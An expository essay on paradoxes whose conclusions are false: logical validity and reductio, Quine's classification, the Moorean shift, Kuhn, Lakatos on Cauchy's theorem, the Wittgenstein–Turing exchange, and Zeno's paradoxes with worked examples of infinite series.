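# Paradoxes with false conclusions that exposed real conceptual errors

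## Paradoxes, fallacies and rejected conclusions

A paradox is an argument that has premises that seem true, steps that seem valid, and a conclusion that seems unacceptable. Some paradoxes have conclusions that sound absurd but are true, while others have conclusions that are false. For example, Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, but faster runners do overtake slower ones.

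Paradoxes with false conclusions can still be worth studying, because people looking for the mistake sometimes find a principle they had also been relying on in unrelated work. The usual examples are Zeno's paradoxes, which involve assumptions about what an endless series of intervals adds up to, and Russell's paradox, which involves assumptions about what sets there are. Historians dispute how far either one caused the reform credited to it. Two contested arguments about artificial intelligence raise a similar question. One holds that advanced agents will maximise expected utility (the average of the values they set on the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The other holds that agents with very different goals will all seek such things as survival and resources. If those conclusions are wrong, the mistake may be confined to the arguments, or it may be in how people think about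 agents generally.

### Validity, soundness and reductio

Logicians call an argument valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can be ridiculous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

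A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, but a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reasons that all popes live at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. While he was in office, the premises and the conclusion were true, but the argument was still invalid. The same form of reasoning would lead to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, since basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

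Reductio ad absurdum ("reduction to absurdity") uses a false conclusion to refute a claim. One assumes the claim, adds facts that nobody disputes, and derives a contradiction, which shows that the claim is false. Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, gives the classic Greek example, a proof that the diagonal and the side of a square have no common unit of length. Suppose they have one, and let the diagonal be *n* units long and the side *m* units, where *n* and *m* are whole numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, *n*² = 2*m*². So *n*² is even, and *n* is even too, since only even numbers have even squares. Write *n* = 2*k*. Then 4*k*² = 2*m*², so *m*² = 2*k*², and *m* is even as well. Both numbers are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common divisor greater than 1. Nobody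 doubts Pythagoras' theorem or the arithmetic of even numbers, so the assumption that a common unit exists must be false.

Rescher also includes looser forms of reductio, in which the assumption leads only to a falsehood or to something implausible. The milder the absurdity, the easier it is for a stubborn opponent to keep the assumption and accept the consequence.

A paradox is like a reductio in which nobody has chosen which assumption to reject. Its premises and the denial of its unacceptable conclusion each seem true, but they cannot all be true. Lycan (2010), in *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, takes this inconsistent set of claims to be the paradox itself. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether we describe a paradox as an argument or as a set, but the set definition is too broad as it stands. Anyone who has sincerely uttered enough sentences has almost certainly contradicted themselves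 somewhere, yet nobody would call the set of all those sentences a paradox. Cowie, in *What are Paradoxes?*, credits that example to the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Darby and Landes (2014), in *There is more to a paradox than credence*, object more generally that no measure based only on how strongly someone believes the claims, individually and together, captures what is paradoxical about them. The set of uttered sentences seems to lack a short, visible route from the claims to the contradiction.

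### Quine's three classes

The standard classification goes back to a 1961 lecture by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *The Ways of Paradox and Other Essays*, Quine (1976) distinguishes veridical paradoxes, falsidical paradoxes and antinomies.

A veridical paradox has a conclusion that seems absurd but is true. Frederic, the hero of *The Pirates of Penzance*, has reached the age of 21 after only five birthdays because he was born on 29 February. Age measures elapsed time, but a birthday requires a matching date, and his comes about once every four years, so a man can be 4*n* years old on his *n*th birthday. Leap-day births are rare enough (Quine puts the chance at about 1 in 1,460) that people forget they are possible, and remembering them resolves the paradox permanently.

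Quine puts the village barber in the same class, though the reason is harder to see. In a certain village, the barber shaves all and only those men in the village who do not shave themselves. The barber is himself a man in the village, so the description applies to him too, and he shaves himself if and only if he does not.

Quine treats the story about the village as an assumption, which the contradiction refutes, as in any reductio. The paradox is therefore a proof that no village contains such a man. The proof uses no facts about villages or shaving, so it holds even though nothing about either seems to rule him out. It assumes only that the barber belongs to the group that the description covers, so a barber who is a woman, or who lives in the next village, avoids the contradiction.

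A falsidical paradox has a conclusion that looks absurd and is false, because the argument for it contains a fallacy. Quine's example is a proof that 2 = 1 from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. The table includes a factorisation (line 4) that Quine leaves to the reader, and the last column substitutes 1 for *x* in every line.

| Line | Equation | How it comes from the line before | With *x* = 1 |
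|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 1 | assumption | 1 = 1 |
| 2 | *x*² = *x* | multiply both sides by *x* | 1 = 1 |
| 3 | *x*² − 1 = *x* − 1 | subtract 1 from both sides | 0 = 0 |
| 4 | (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) = 1 × (*x* − 1) | factorise the left side | 2 × 0 = 1 × 0 |
| 5 | *x* + 1 = 1 | divide both sides by *x* − 1 | 2 = 1 |

The proof is correct through line 4. To get line 5, it divides by *x* − 1, which is 0. But *ac* = *bc* implies *a* = *b* only if *c* is not zero, and writing the divisor as *x* − 1 makes it easy to miss that it is zero.

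Rescher uses a short reductio to show why a nonzero number cannot be divided by zero. Let *x* be a number other than 0, and suppose that *x* ÷ 0 is a definite quantity *Q*. Then *x* = 0 × *Q* = 0, which contradicts the assumption that *x* is not 0. This argument does not cover 0 ÷ 0, the case that arises in De Morgan's line 4. In that case, the equation 0 = 0 × *Q* is true for every *Q*, including 1 and 2, so the division does not determine a single number.

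The mistake in De Morgan's proof is an illegitimate step, but Lycan points out that one can always replace such a step with a false premise. If we add the premise "for any numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *ac* = *bc* then *a* = *b*", line 5 follows validly, and the proof has one false premise and no fallacy. Quine calls an assumption like this a buried premise when an argument needs it but does not state it. Replacing steps with premises makes the search for errors more orderly, because one can list everything an argument relies on, including its rules, and check whether each item is true.

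An antinomy reaches a contradiction by accepted ways of reasoning, so one of those ways must change. Quine illustrates the class with a paradox that Kurt Grelling devised in 1908. Some adjectives describe themselves, such as "short", which is a short word, and "English", which is an English word. Adjectives that do not describe themselves, such as "long" and "German", are called heterological. If "heterological" is itself heterological, it describes itself, and so it is not heterological. If it is not heterological, it does not describe itself, and so it is heterological.

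The barber paradox can be resolved by rejecting its story, but Grelling's paradox involves only a defined word. Quine shows that even the definition is unnecessary, because the ordinary phrase "not true of self" leads to the same contradiction. The argument relies on a principle that speakers use all the time without stating it: "red" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is red, and so on for every such expression. Applying this principle to "not true of self", with that phrase itself as the thing in question, produces the contradiction. One repair, which Quine traces to the work of Bertrand Russell and Alfred Tarski, numbers the uses of "true" and lets each apply only to expressions whose own uses of "true" carry lower numbers. This avoids the contradiction, but nobody talks that way, and Quine concedes that every solution is desperate.

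### How the class depends on period and wording

Quine thought that a paradox's classification could change over time. Zeno's argument about Achilles is falsidical for a modern reader, who knows that an endless series of shrinking intervals can have a finite sum. Quine argues that people in Zeno's day assumed the contrary when they thought about time, so the same argument must have been a genuine antinomy for them. As he puts it, "One man's antinomy is another man's falsidical paradox". He expects attitudes to his own period's repairs to change in the same way. Convergent series would have looked as artificial to Zeno as numbered truth did to Quine's contemporaries, and readers two thousand years later may find the numbers natural.

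Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, has the same form as the barber paradox, but Quine counts only Russell's as an antinomy, because people had assumed that such a set exists, while nobody had believed in such a barber. How much people must revise after a paradox therefore depends on how much else they had based on the claim they must give up, which the logic of the argument does not settle.

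Paradox is still not a matter of private opinion. Cowie imagines an "Irrational Ian", who believes that grass is green and that grass is coloured, but also that green is not a colour. Ian can derive a conclusion that troubles him, but he has not discovered a paradox. On the reading Cowie considers, a claim's plausibility depends on the information available to inquirers at the time. Zeno's assumption about endless series may have been plausible by that standard, unlike Ian's belief about green.

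Lycan also thinks the classes are defective because they depend on which claim one calls the conclusion. Quine classes the barber as a veridical paradox because he takes its conclusion to be that there is no such barber, which is true. But the argument can also start by asserting that the barber exists and conclude that he both does and does not shave himself, which is a contradiction. Neither version contains a bad step. The second version is not veridical, because its conclusion is false, and if "fallacy" means a bad step, it is not falsidical either. Lycan calls such a case "premiss-flawed" and finds it odd that Quine has no place for it.

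A valid argument from *P*₁ and *P*₂ to *C* establishes only that *P*₁, *P*₂ and not-*C* cannot all be true. One person can use it to argue for *C*, while another can start from not-*C* and argue against *P*₁. Two people can therefore agree that the claims are inconsistent but classify the paradox differently, because they disagree about which claim is least plausible. On Lycan's view, to call a paradox veridical is to assume that one's own solution is correct. He would drop Quine's labels "veridical" and "falsidical" and distinguish only between paradoxes with an identifiable faulty claim and antinomies, treating the difference as one of degree. A paradox is a real antinomy when all its claims are highly plausible and the least plausible is only slightly less so than the rest.

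Quine partly concedes the point about wording, since he says that the barber is veridical *if* we take its proposition to be that no village contains such a man. The concession makes little difference for the barber, because we must reject the supposition that he exists however we word the conclusion. Lycan's point about direction matters more, because the parties to a live dispute often disagree about the direction.

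### The Moorean shift

The philosopher G. E. Moore made this backward kind of reply famous by using it against sceptics about the external world. He was more certain that their conclusion was false than he was of their premises, so he rejected a premise. University of Glasgow notes on the argument for atheism from suffering give the schema for this "G. E. Moore shift". One side argues from *p* and *q* to *r*, and the other argues from not-*r* and *q* to not-*p*. If either argument is valid, so is the other, and the question becomes which is more reasonable to accept. Frances, in *The Epistemic Consequences of Paradox*, stresses that people who make this move keep their original belief with little or no loss of confidence, even while admitting that they have not yet found a flaw in the argument against it. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks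 when such a refusal is justified and when it is dogmatic, though nobody would hesitate to make it against De Morgan's proof.

The shift leaves open which premise to reject, though. If *p* and *q* together entail *r*, and *r* is false, it follows only that *p* and *q* are not both true. The person replying reaches not-*p* only by deciding to keep *q*. Frances adds that a cautious reasoner should not immediately blame the premises, since the derivation may contain an equivocation or rely on a faulty rule of inference.

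A false conclusion reveals little about any single premise. Cowie notes that if two equally probable premises entail something known to be false, neither can have a probability above one half. With ten such premises, the limit rises to nine tenths, so each may still seem plausible on its own. A diagnosis has to identify which premise or step is wrong and explain why it was persuasive. For example, a pupil who knows that 2 is not 1 can reject De Morgan's proof without seeing that it divides by zero, and can then make the same mistake in the next exercise.

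## Three views of what a rejected argument is worth

Finding the division by zero in De Morgan's proof helps the pupil but changes nothing in mathematics, because mathematicians already knew not to divide by zero. A mistake like this is a slip, which affects only one argument. A shared error is a false principle that people also relied on elsewhere, so correcting it means rechecking other work.

People disagree about how often a rejected argument exposes a shared error, and about how much credit it deserves when it does. Some think such arguments are among the best ways of finding shared errors. Others think unrelated work usually uncovers the errors, and writers connect them with the paradox afterwards. A third, more dismissive view is that we can reject the conclusion and move on without finding the mistake.

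### Kuhn on thought experiments

In *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that imagined cases can expose shared errors. He asked how anyone could learn about the world from a thought experiment, since it involves no new observation. His answer begins with experiments on children by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget.

Piaget showed children two toy cars, one red and one blue, and asked after each run which had gone faster. In one run, both cars started from the same line, but the red car left later and caught the blue one at the goal. A typical child said that the blue car had gone faster, although the red car had covered the same distance in less time. Kuhn inferred that these children called a car "faster" if it arrived first or was ahead for most of the way. Piaget then started the red car so late that it had to race to catch up. The same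 child now chose the red car and explained that they had watched it.

The child was therefore using two tests of speed, which car was ahead and which was visibly moving fast. The tests usually agree, because a fast-moving car usually gets there first. When the car that looked slower still reached the goal first, children called one car faster and then, a moment later, the other. Some noticed that their answers kept switching and worked out the adult concept themselves. Kuhn points out that a child who used only the first test could have learned nothing from the cars, because that child's answers would never have conflicted.

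Kuhn thought Galileo put his readers in the same position in the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). Aristotle had defined the quicker of two bodies as the one that covers more distance in the same time, or the same distance in less time. Galileo's characters compare a ball that falls straight down with one that rolls down a smooth slope from the same height. They are ready to call the falling ball faster, but they also accept that both reach the bottom at the same speed.

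Suppose the drop is 5 metres, the slope is 10 metres long, the ball on the slope slides without friction, and a falling ball speeds up by 10 metres per second every second.

| Motion | Distance | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight fall | 5 m | 1.00 s | 5.0 m/s |
| Slope, first half | 5 m | 1.41 s | 3.5 m/s |
| Slope, second half | 5 m | 0.59 s | 8.5 m/s |
| Slope, whole length | 10 m | 2.00 s | 5.0 m/s |

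The falling ball covers 5 metres in less time than the other ball takes over the first 5 metres of the slope, but in more time than it takes over the last 5. Over their whole paths, the two balls have the same average speed, and both reach the bottom at 10 metres per second. Aristotle's definition gives no single answer because it does not distinguish speed over a distance from speed at an instant.

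Kuhn did not think Aristotle's concept was contradictory in itself. If every body moved at a constant speed, the two kinds of speed would always agree and nobody would need to separate them. The concept failed because bodies speed up and slow down. Galileo's readers already knew this, but they had not noticed that their word for speed worked only if speeds were constant. Kuhn concluded that they learned about both the world and their own word without observing anything new.

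This is a good example of a shared error, since Aristotle's followers used the same notion of speed throughout their account of motion. It is a weaker example of a paradox producing a new idea. Galileo's argument taught the distinction between speed at an instant and speed over a whole motion, but scholars at Oxford had drawn it about three centuries earlier. Nersessian (1991), in *Why Do Thought Experiments Work?*, nevertheless agrees with Kuhn that thought experiments have been central to major conceptual changes.

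### Lakatos and the hidden lemma

In *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos described how a false conclusion can improve a theory. Most of it is an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's formula, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. A pupil then brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

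One response is to say that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and it keeps the formula but doesn't explain why the proof failed. He prefers to search the proof for the lemma (a smaller claim that the proof relies on) that the hollow cube violates, which here is the assumption that the surface will stretch flat once one face is removed. The improved theorem includes this assumption as a condition. Often nobody had stated the lemma before, and Lakatos calls such a lemma hidden. Quine calls this a buried premise, but Lakatos adds that finding it can produce a better theorem.

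His best example from real mathematics is a theorem that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1821. According to the theorem, if every term of an endless series is a continuous function of *x*, and the series converges, then its sum is continuous too. A continuous function is, roughly, one without jumps. But consider this series, for *x* from 0 to 1:

*x* + (*x*² − *x*) + (*x*³ − *x*²) + …

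Every term is continuous. Most of the terms cancel, so the first *n* add up to *x*ⁿ. If *x* is less than 1, *x*ⁿ shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so the series adds up to 0. If *x* is 1, the sum is 1. The sum therefore jumps at *x* = 1, which the theorem rules out.

The usual proof splits the sum *s*(*x*) into the first *n* terms, *s*ₙ(*x*), and a remainder, *r*ₙ(*x*). A small change in *x* changes *s*ₙ(*x*) only slightly, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. Convergence makes the remainder small if *n* is large. So a small change in *x* seems to change the whole sum only slightly.

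The gap in the proof is that it needs one *n* that works for all nearby values of *x*, and in the example no single *n* works for every *x* below 1. The remainder at any such *x* has size *x*ⁿ, so getting it below 0.1 takes 22 terms at *x* = 0.9, 230 terms at *x* = 0.99 and 2,302 terms at *x* = 0.999. Mathematicians call the missing condition uniform convergence. It requires that for every positive ε, there is an *N* such that |*r*ₙ(*x*)| < ε for all *n* ≥ *N* and every *x* in the range.

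Niels Abel pointed out in 1826 that the theorem seemed to have exceptions, and gave a series of sines as an example. In 1847, Philipp Seidel reasoned that if the theorem was not generally true, its proof must contain a hidden assumption, and he found it by examining the proof. Lakatos recommends this procedure. The new condition, uniform convergence, also justifies integrating a series one term at a time, which mathematicians had often done without checking.

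Błaszczyk, Katz and Sherry (2012), in *Ten misconceptions from the history of analysis and their debunking*, reject the view that Cauchy's 1821 theorem was false and that he corrected it in 1853 by adding uniform convergence. They object to histories that treat earlier mathematicians as if they were working towards the modern definitions, which use limits and ordinary real numbers. Cauchy defined a continuous function as one in which an infinitely small change in *x* always produces an infinitely small change in the function.

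If Cauchy's *x* could also take values infinitely close to 1, the series above would not be a counterexample. At *x* = 1 − 1/*n*, the size of the remainder is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches about 0.37 as *n* grows. When *n* is infinitely large, *x* is infinitely close to 1 but the remainder is not infinitely small, so the series does not converge there and the theorem does not apply to it. Lakatos himself later defended a reading of this kind in a paper published after his death.

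On that reading, Cauchy's proof had no hidden lemma, and the mistake was made by readers who applied his theorem only to real numbers. Cauchy may not have had either reading clearly in mind. Seidel's discovery holds on both, because anyone who works only with real numbers needs the extra condition. But mathematicians could also find the condition in another way. Karl Weierstrass was already using uniform convergence in 1841, in work on power series that he left unpublished for decades.

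### Credit given in retrospect

Quine wrote that the discovery of a paradox had more than once been the occasion for major reconstruction at the foundations of thought. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that paradoxes cause much reconstruction. On the sceptic's view, the principle that replaces the faulty one usually comes from people working on something else. Later writers notice that it also resolves an old paradox and write as if the paradox had led to it.

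One good reason to expect this is that a contradiction does not identify which premise is false, so people normally need other knowledge to choose a repair. Teaching also distorts the record. A paradox quickly shows students why a definition matters, so textbook chapters start with it even if the people who wrote the definition were not thinking about it.

Textbooks keep the paradoxes that a later theory resolved and drop the many puzzles that led to nothing useful, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how productive paradoxes are. The historian Paolo Mancosu, whom Błaszczyk and colleagues quote, makes a related complaint that writers on the history of infinity praise or blame earlier authors according to whether they might have anticipated Georg Cantor, the founder of modern set theory.

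Dates, drafts and stated reasons can settle such questions in particular cases. If people knew of a paradox for centuries before changing the relevant principle, and did so soon after a new practical need arose, the need is probably the better explanation. Seidel's paper is evidence for the opposite explanation, because he started from the failure of the theorem. The sceptic's point concerns only what causes principles to change, and a paradox can be good evidence of a shared error for centuries without anyone acting on it.

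### Wittgenstein, Turing and the falling bridge

The Moorean shift is a reason to think that even this much interest in paradoxes may be excessive. In the liar paradox, someone who says "I am lying" is lying if the statement is true and telling the truth if it is false. Most people reject the paradox's conclusion, think no more about it, and keep using the word "true".

Ludwig Wittgenstein defended a similar attitude in lectures at Cambridge in 1939. Many of the meetings were largely conversation, according to the publisher of *Wittgenstein’s Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*. The mathematician Alan Turing attended and often disagreed with him. *Contradictions and falling bridges* (Matthíasson, 2020) follows their argument closely.

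Wittgenstein's response to the liar paradox was "Well, so what?" He granted that we might wonder why "I am lying" leads to a contradiction and "I am eating" does not, but he saw no reason to worry. Turing replied that people usually take a contradiction as a sign that they have done something wrong, but that he could not find the mistake here. Wittgenstein answered that nothing was wrong and asked where the harm would come. *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (2013) quotes Turing's answer that the real harm comes only with an application, in which a bridge may fall down.

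The danger Turing had in mind arises because, in standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose we have proved both *A* and not-*A*. We can infer "*A* or *B*" from *A*, whatever *B* is. We can then infer *B* from "*A* or *B*" and not-*A*. This would let us prove, for example, that 12 × 12 = 150.

Wittgenstein proposed that we draw no conclusions from a contradiction. Turing objected that giving up the rule "anything follows from a contradiction" would not be enough, because people could still derive anything by other rules. The two steps above show how, using only ordinary inferences. Matthíasson says the standard modern answer is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, whose weaker rules do not let everything follow from a contradiction.

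Turing also gave a more practical version of the objection. The logician Gottlob Frege had built a system for arithmetic in which Russell's paradox arises. If we taught someone to multiply in Frege's system, Turing said, that person could use the paradox to get a wrong product. Clerks who followed all the rules might then design a bridge that collapsed, and find the contradiction only afterwards.

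Wittgenstein insisted that this could happen only if the engineers had used a wrong natural law or somebody had miscalculated. He thought Turing was adding a third possibility, that the calculus itself was wrong, and he rejected it. The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing in 1977. He described engineers who recheck their data and physics after the collapse and find no errors in either, because the fault is in the logic.

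Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein by considering two cases. If the engineers have adopted rules that block inferences from contradictions, a clerk who makes such an inference has miscalculated, and careful checking will find the mistake. If their system yields both *F* = *ma* and *F* ≠ *ma*, the bridge is in danger because *F* ≠ *ma* is false. A consistent system with a false law of motion would be just as dangerous, so the contradiction adds no special risk.

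This is a good defence of the claim that contradictions are not uniquely harmful, but it is less useful to someone who wants to reject the conclusion and do nothing else. Engineers who adopt weaker rules of logic have already made a fairly drastic repair, since they must give up at least one inference they used to trust. Those who find that their system yields a false law must diagnose which axiom is responsible before they build again.

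Wittgenstein may not have been denying that the bridge would fall. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) presents him as examining what Turing's claim meant, without disputing that such disasters could happen. He conceded that contradictions in orders and descriptions cause confusion, and that people may then not know what to do. Turing agreed that harm requires an application, so their disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Ignoring the liar paradox may be safe because nobody designs anything from it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* calls refusing to think about it a weak reaction, because the refusal provides no useful diagnosis.

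### Four questions for testing a paradox

The disagreements above come down to four questions, though none of these writers sets them out together:

1. Did people rely on the faulty step outside the argument?
2. Does the diagnosis explain why the argument persuaded them?
3. Does the repair solve anything besides the paradox?
4. Did the paradox bring the repair about?

The answers can differ within a single case.

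| Case | Relied on elsewhere? | Persuasion explained? | Repair useful elsewhere? | Paradox led to repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan's proof that 2 = 1 | No | Yes, *x* − 1 does not look like zero | No new repair | No |
| Galileo's slope | Yes | Yes, the two kinds of speed agree in uniform motion | Yes, for describing acceleration | No, the distinction was older |
| Cauchy's theorem, read with real numbers only | Yes | Yes, the remainder shrinks at each separate *x* | Yes, for integrating series | For Seidel, but apparently not for Weierstrass |

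The error in De Morgan's proof is fully diagnosed but is only a slip, so explaining why people find an argument convincing does not show that their mistake is important. Galileo's slope exposes a shared error even though the repair came first. Someone who thinks credit usually comes in retrospect would expect many cases like Galileo's, with "yes" in the first three columns and "no" in the last. Someone who thinks rejecting the conclusion is enough would expect "no" in the first column of almost every row.

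The question about persuasion is close to a distinction Chihara drew in 1979 between the diagnostic and preventative problems of a paradox. The diagnostic problem is to find what is deceiving us and, if possible, explain how and why. The preventative problem is to design a language or logic that keeps the useful features of the concepts involved but prevents the paradox. *Paradoxes and the Foundations of Semantics and Metaphysics* (Eklund, 2000) quotes and criticises this distinction.

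Eklund agrees that the distinction matters but thinks that Chihara ties it too closely to his own view that the liar comes from the conventions that give "true" its meaning. Someone who thinks the language is in good order could treat the deception as a matter for psychologists, like a visual illusion, and would see no need to reform the language, only to describe it correctly. Eklund proposes that in some paradoxes, understanding the words disposes people to accept a premise or step that is wrong. On this account, anyone who understands "true" is inclined to accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. If that is right, this inclination explains both why the liar persuades people and why they rely on its faulty principle everywhere else.

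A repair can prevent a paradox without explaining it. Čulina (2023), in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, criticises Alfred Tarski's repair on these grounds. Tarski allowed people to discuss the truth of sentences in one language only in a richer language. This prevents the liar paradox, but Tarski did not analyse the mechanism that produces it. Čulina still considers the separation of languages very fruitful for mathematics and science. Chemists, for example, can describe reactions in one language and use a richer one to discuss which descriptions are true. Tarski's repair therefore does poorly on the question about persuasion but well on the question about other uses. Chihara's two problems cover neither other uses nor the historical question of what led people to the repair. Solving both problems would therefore leave open whether the paradox deserves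 credit for the repair.

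## Zeno's paradoxes and the sum of an infinite series

Zeno's wording of the Achilles paradox has not survived. The surviving sources are a short summary by Aristotle, who wrote about a century later, and some remarks by Simplicius, a commentator from the sixth century AD. In Aristotle's summary, translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno of Elea* (2008), the fastest runner can never overtake the slowest, because the pursuer must first reach the point where the other started, so the slower runner is always some way ahead. Simplicius identifies the slower runner as a tortoise, though a drinking cup from the mid-fifth century BC already shows a hero racing a large tortoise.

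Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres per second and the tortoise, which has a 100-metre head start, moves at 1 metre per second. In each stage, Achilles runs to where the tortoise was when the stage began.

| Stage | Achilles runs | Time for the stage | Total time | Tortoise's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 10 s | 10 s | 10 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 1 s | 11 s | 1 m |
| 3 | 1 m | 0.1 s | 11.1 s | 0.1 m |
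| 4 | 0.1 m | 0.01 s | 11.11 s | 0.01 m |

The table could continue forever, and the lead would never reach zero.

After *t* seconds, Achilles has run 10*t* metres and the tortoise is at the 100 + *t* metre mark, so he draws level when *t* = 100/9, or about 11.11 seconds. But this calculation does not identify Zeno's mistake, and neither does watching a race. Simplicius relates that Diogenes the Cynic answered Zeno by silently standing up and walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* points out that this would not have impressed a follower of Parmenides, who taught that change is an illusion.

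One way to set out the argument is:

1. Before Achilles catches the tortoise, he must complete infinitely many stages.
2. Each stage takes some time.
3. Therefore, he needs an infinite time to catch it.

The first two claims are true, but the third follows only with the hidden premise that infinitely many intervals of time, however short, must add up to an infinite time. Without that premise, we can conclude only that the tortoise is ahead at the end of every stage. Every stage ends before Achilles catches the tortoise at 100/9 seconds, so this means only that he does not catch it earlier.

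Zeno may have been assuming something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes* lists five possible assumptions: that Achilles has too far to run, too little time, too many places to visit, no final step, or too many tasks. The historical record does not show which one Zeno made. But he apparently relied on a similar premise about length when he argued against the existence of many things. He divided a body into infinitely many parts, each with some size, and concluded that the body must be infinitely large.

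Achilles can catch the tortoise even though the sequence of steps has no final one. He passes the 100, 110, 111 and 111.1 metre marks, and so on, without catching the tortoise at any of them. He catches it at 1000/9 metres, which is not on that list but comes after every point on it. Cantor's nineteenth-century theory of infinite orderings allows an endless list to be followed by a further item.

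### Defining the sum

Nobody can add infinitely many numbers one after another, so we need to define what it means for the stages to add up to 100/9 seconds. The modern definition starts with the limit of a sequence. A sequence *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, … has the limit *L* if, for every positive number ε, there is a whole number *N* such that |*s*ₙ − *L*| < ε for every *n* ≥ *N*. In other words, however small a margin we choose, every term from some point on is within that margin of *L*.

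The partial sums of a series are the totals of its first term, its first two terms, its first three terms, and so on. If the partial sums have a limit, the series converges, and its sum is that limit. Otherwise, the series diverges and has no sum.

Let *s*ₙ be the time that Achilles takes over the first *n* stages:

*s*ₙ = 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … + 10/10ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by 10 moves every term one place along:

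*s*ₙ/10 = 1 + 0.1 + … + 10/10ⁿ⁻¹ + 10/10ⁿ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (9/10)*s*ₙ = 10 − 10/10ⁿ, so

*s*ₙ = 100/9 − 100/(9 × 10ⁿ).

Every partial sum is therefore less than 100/9, and each further stage divides the shortfall by ten. The partial sums are within a thousandth of a second of 100/9 from the fifth stage on, when the shortfall is about 0.00011 seconds. For any other positive margin ε, the partial sums are within ε of 100/9 from stage *N* on if 10ᴺ is greater than 100/(9ε). Their limit, and so the sum of the series, is 100/9 seconds.

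This definition of the sum agrees with the time a clock would measure, so it is more than an arbitrary convention. All the stages fit without overlapping into the first 100/9 seconds of the race, so together they cannot take longer than that. They cannot fit into a shorter period, because the partial sums eventually exceed any number below 100/9.

### Why shrinking terms are not enough

The fact that the stages keep getting shorter does not by itself prove that their total is finite. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink towards zero, but its partial sums eventually exceed any number. The terms 1/3 + 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on, so the sum grows by more than 1/2 each time. Nicole Oresme gave this proof in the fourteenth century.

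We can build a race from this series. Suppose Achilles again runs at 10 metres per second, but the tortoise starts only 10 metres ahead and speeds up at each stage. It moves at 5 metres per second in the first stage, about 6.67 in the second, 7.5 in the third, and 10*n*/(*n* + 1) in stage *n*. Its lead shrinks from 10 metres to 5, then to 3.33, then to 2.5, so the stages take 1 second, 1/2 second, 1/3 second, and so on. Achilles completes 12,366 stages in the first ten seconds, but he never catches the tortoise, even though it is always slower than he is.

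In this second race, Zeno's conclusion is true. The tortoise is slightly ahead at the end of every stage in both races, so its lead at each stage doesn't determine whether Achilles catches it. That depends on whether the sum of the stage times converges.

We can calculate the total of the original series with algebra, but only by assuming that the total exists, which is what Zeno would dispute. Call the total *S*. A tenth of *S* is the same series without its first term, so *S*/10 = *S* − 10, and *S* = 100/9. This is the right answer, but the same method applied to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … gives *S* = 1 + 2*S*, and so *S* = −1.

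The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … seems to give 0. But the series can also be written as 1 − (1 − 1 + 1 − …), where the part in parentheses is the original series, so the sum also seems to be 1 − 0 = 1. This intuitive reasoning implies that 1 = 0. On the modern definition, the series has no sum, because its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. No number is less than 1/2 away from both, so the condition for a limit fails when ε is 1/2.

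A full reply to Zeno must therefore show that his series has a finite sum, not just that some infinite series do. This requires a general account of when series converge.

### The Arrow

Zeno's Arrow paradox has a different hidden premise. At any instant, a flying arrow occupies a space exactly its own size. Zeno held that anything that does so is at rest. If the flight consists entirely of instants, the arrow is at rest throughout it.

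Aristotle replied that time does not consist of instants. In the usual modern reply, it does, but an arrow's motion at an instant does not depend only on what happens within that instant. Speed is distance divided by time, which for a single instant gives 0/0. As in De Morgan's proof, 0/0 has no definite value, so it does not give a speed of zero.

Velocity at an instant is instead the limit of the average velocities over shorter and shorter intervals around or ending at that instant. Take the ball from Galileo's comparison, which falls 5*t*² metres in *t* seconds and lands after one second. Its average speed over the last *h* seconds is

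(5 − 5(1 − *h*)²)/*h* = 10 − 5*h* metres per second.

The average speed is 9.5 metres per second over the last tenth of a second and 9.95 over the last hundredth. We can bring it as close to 10 as we like by making *h* small enough, and we never divide by zero because *h* is never zero. The ball therefore lands at 10 metres per second, although it covers no distance in the instant when it lands.

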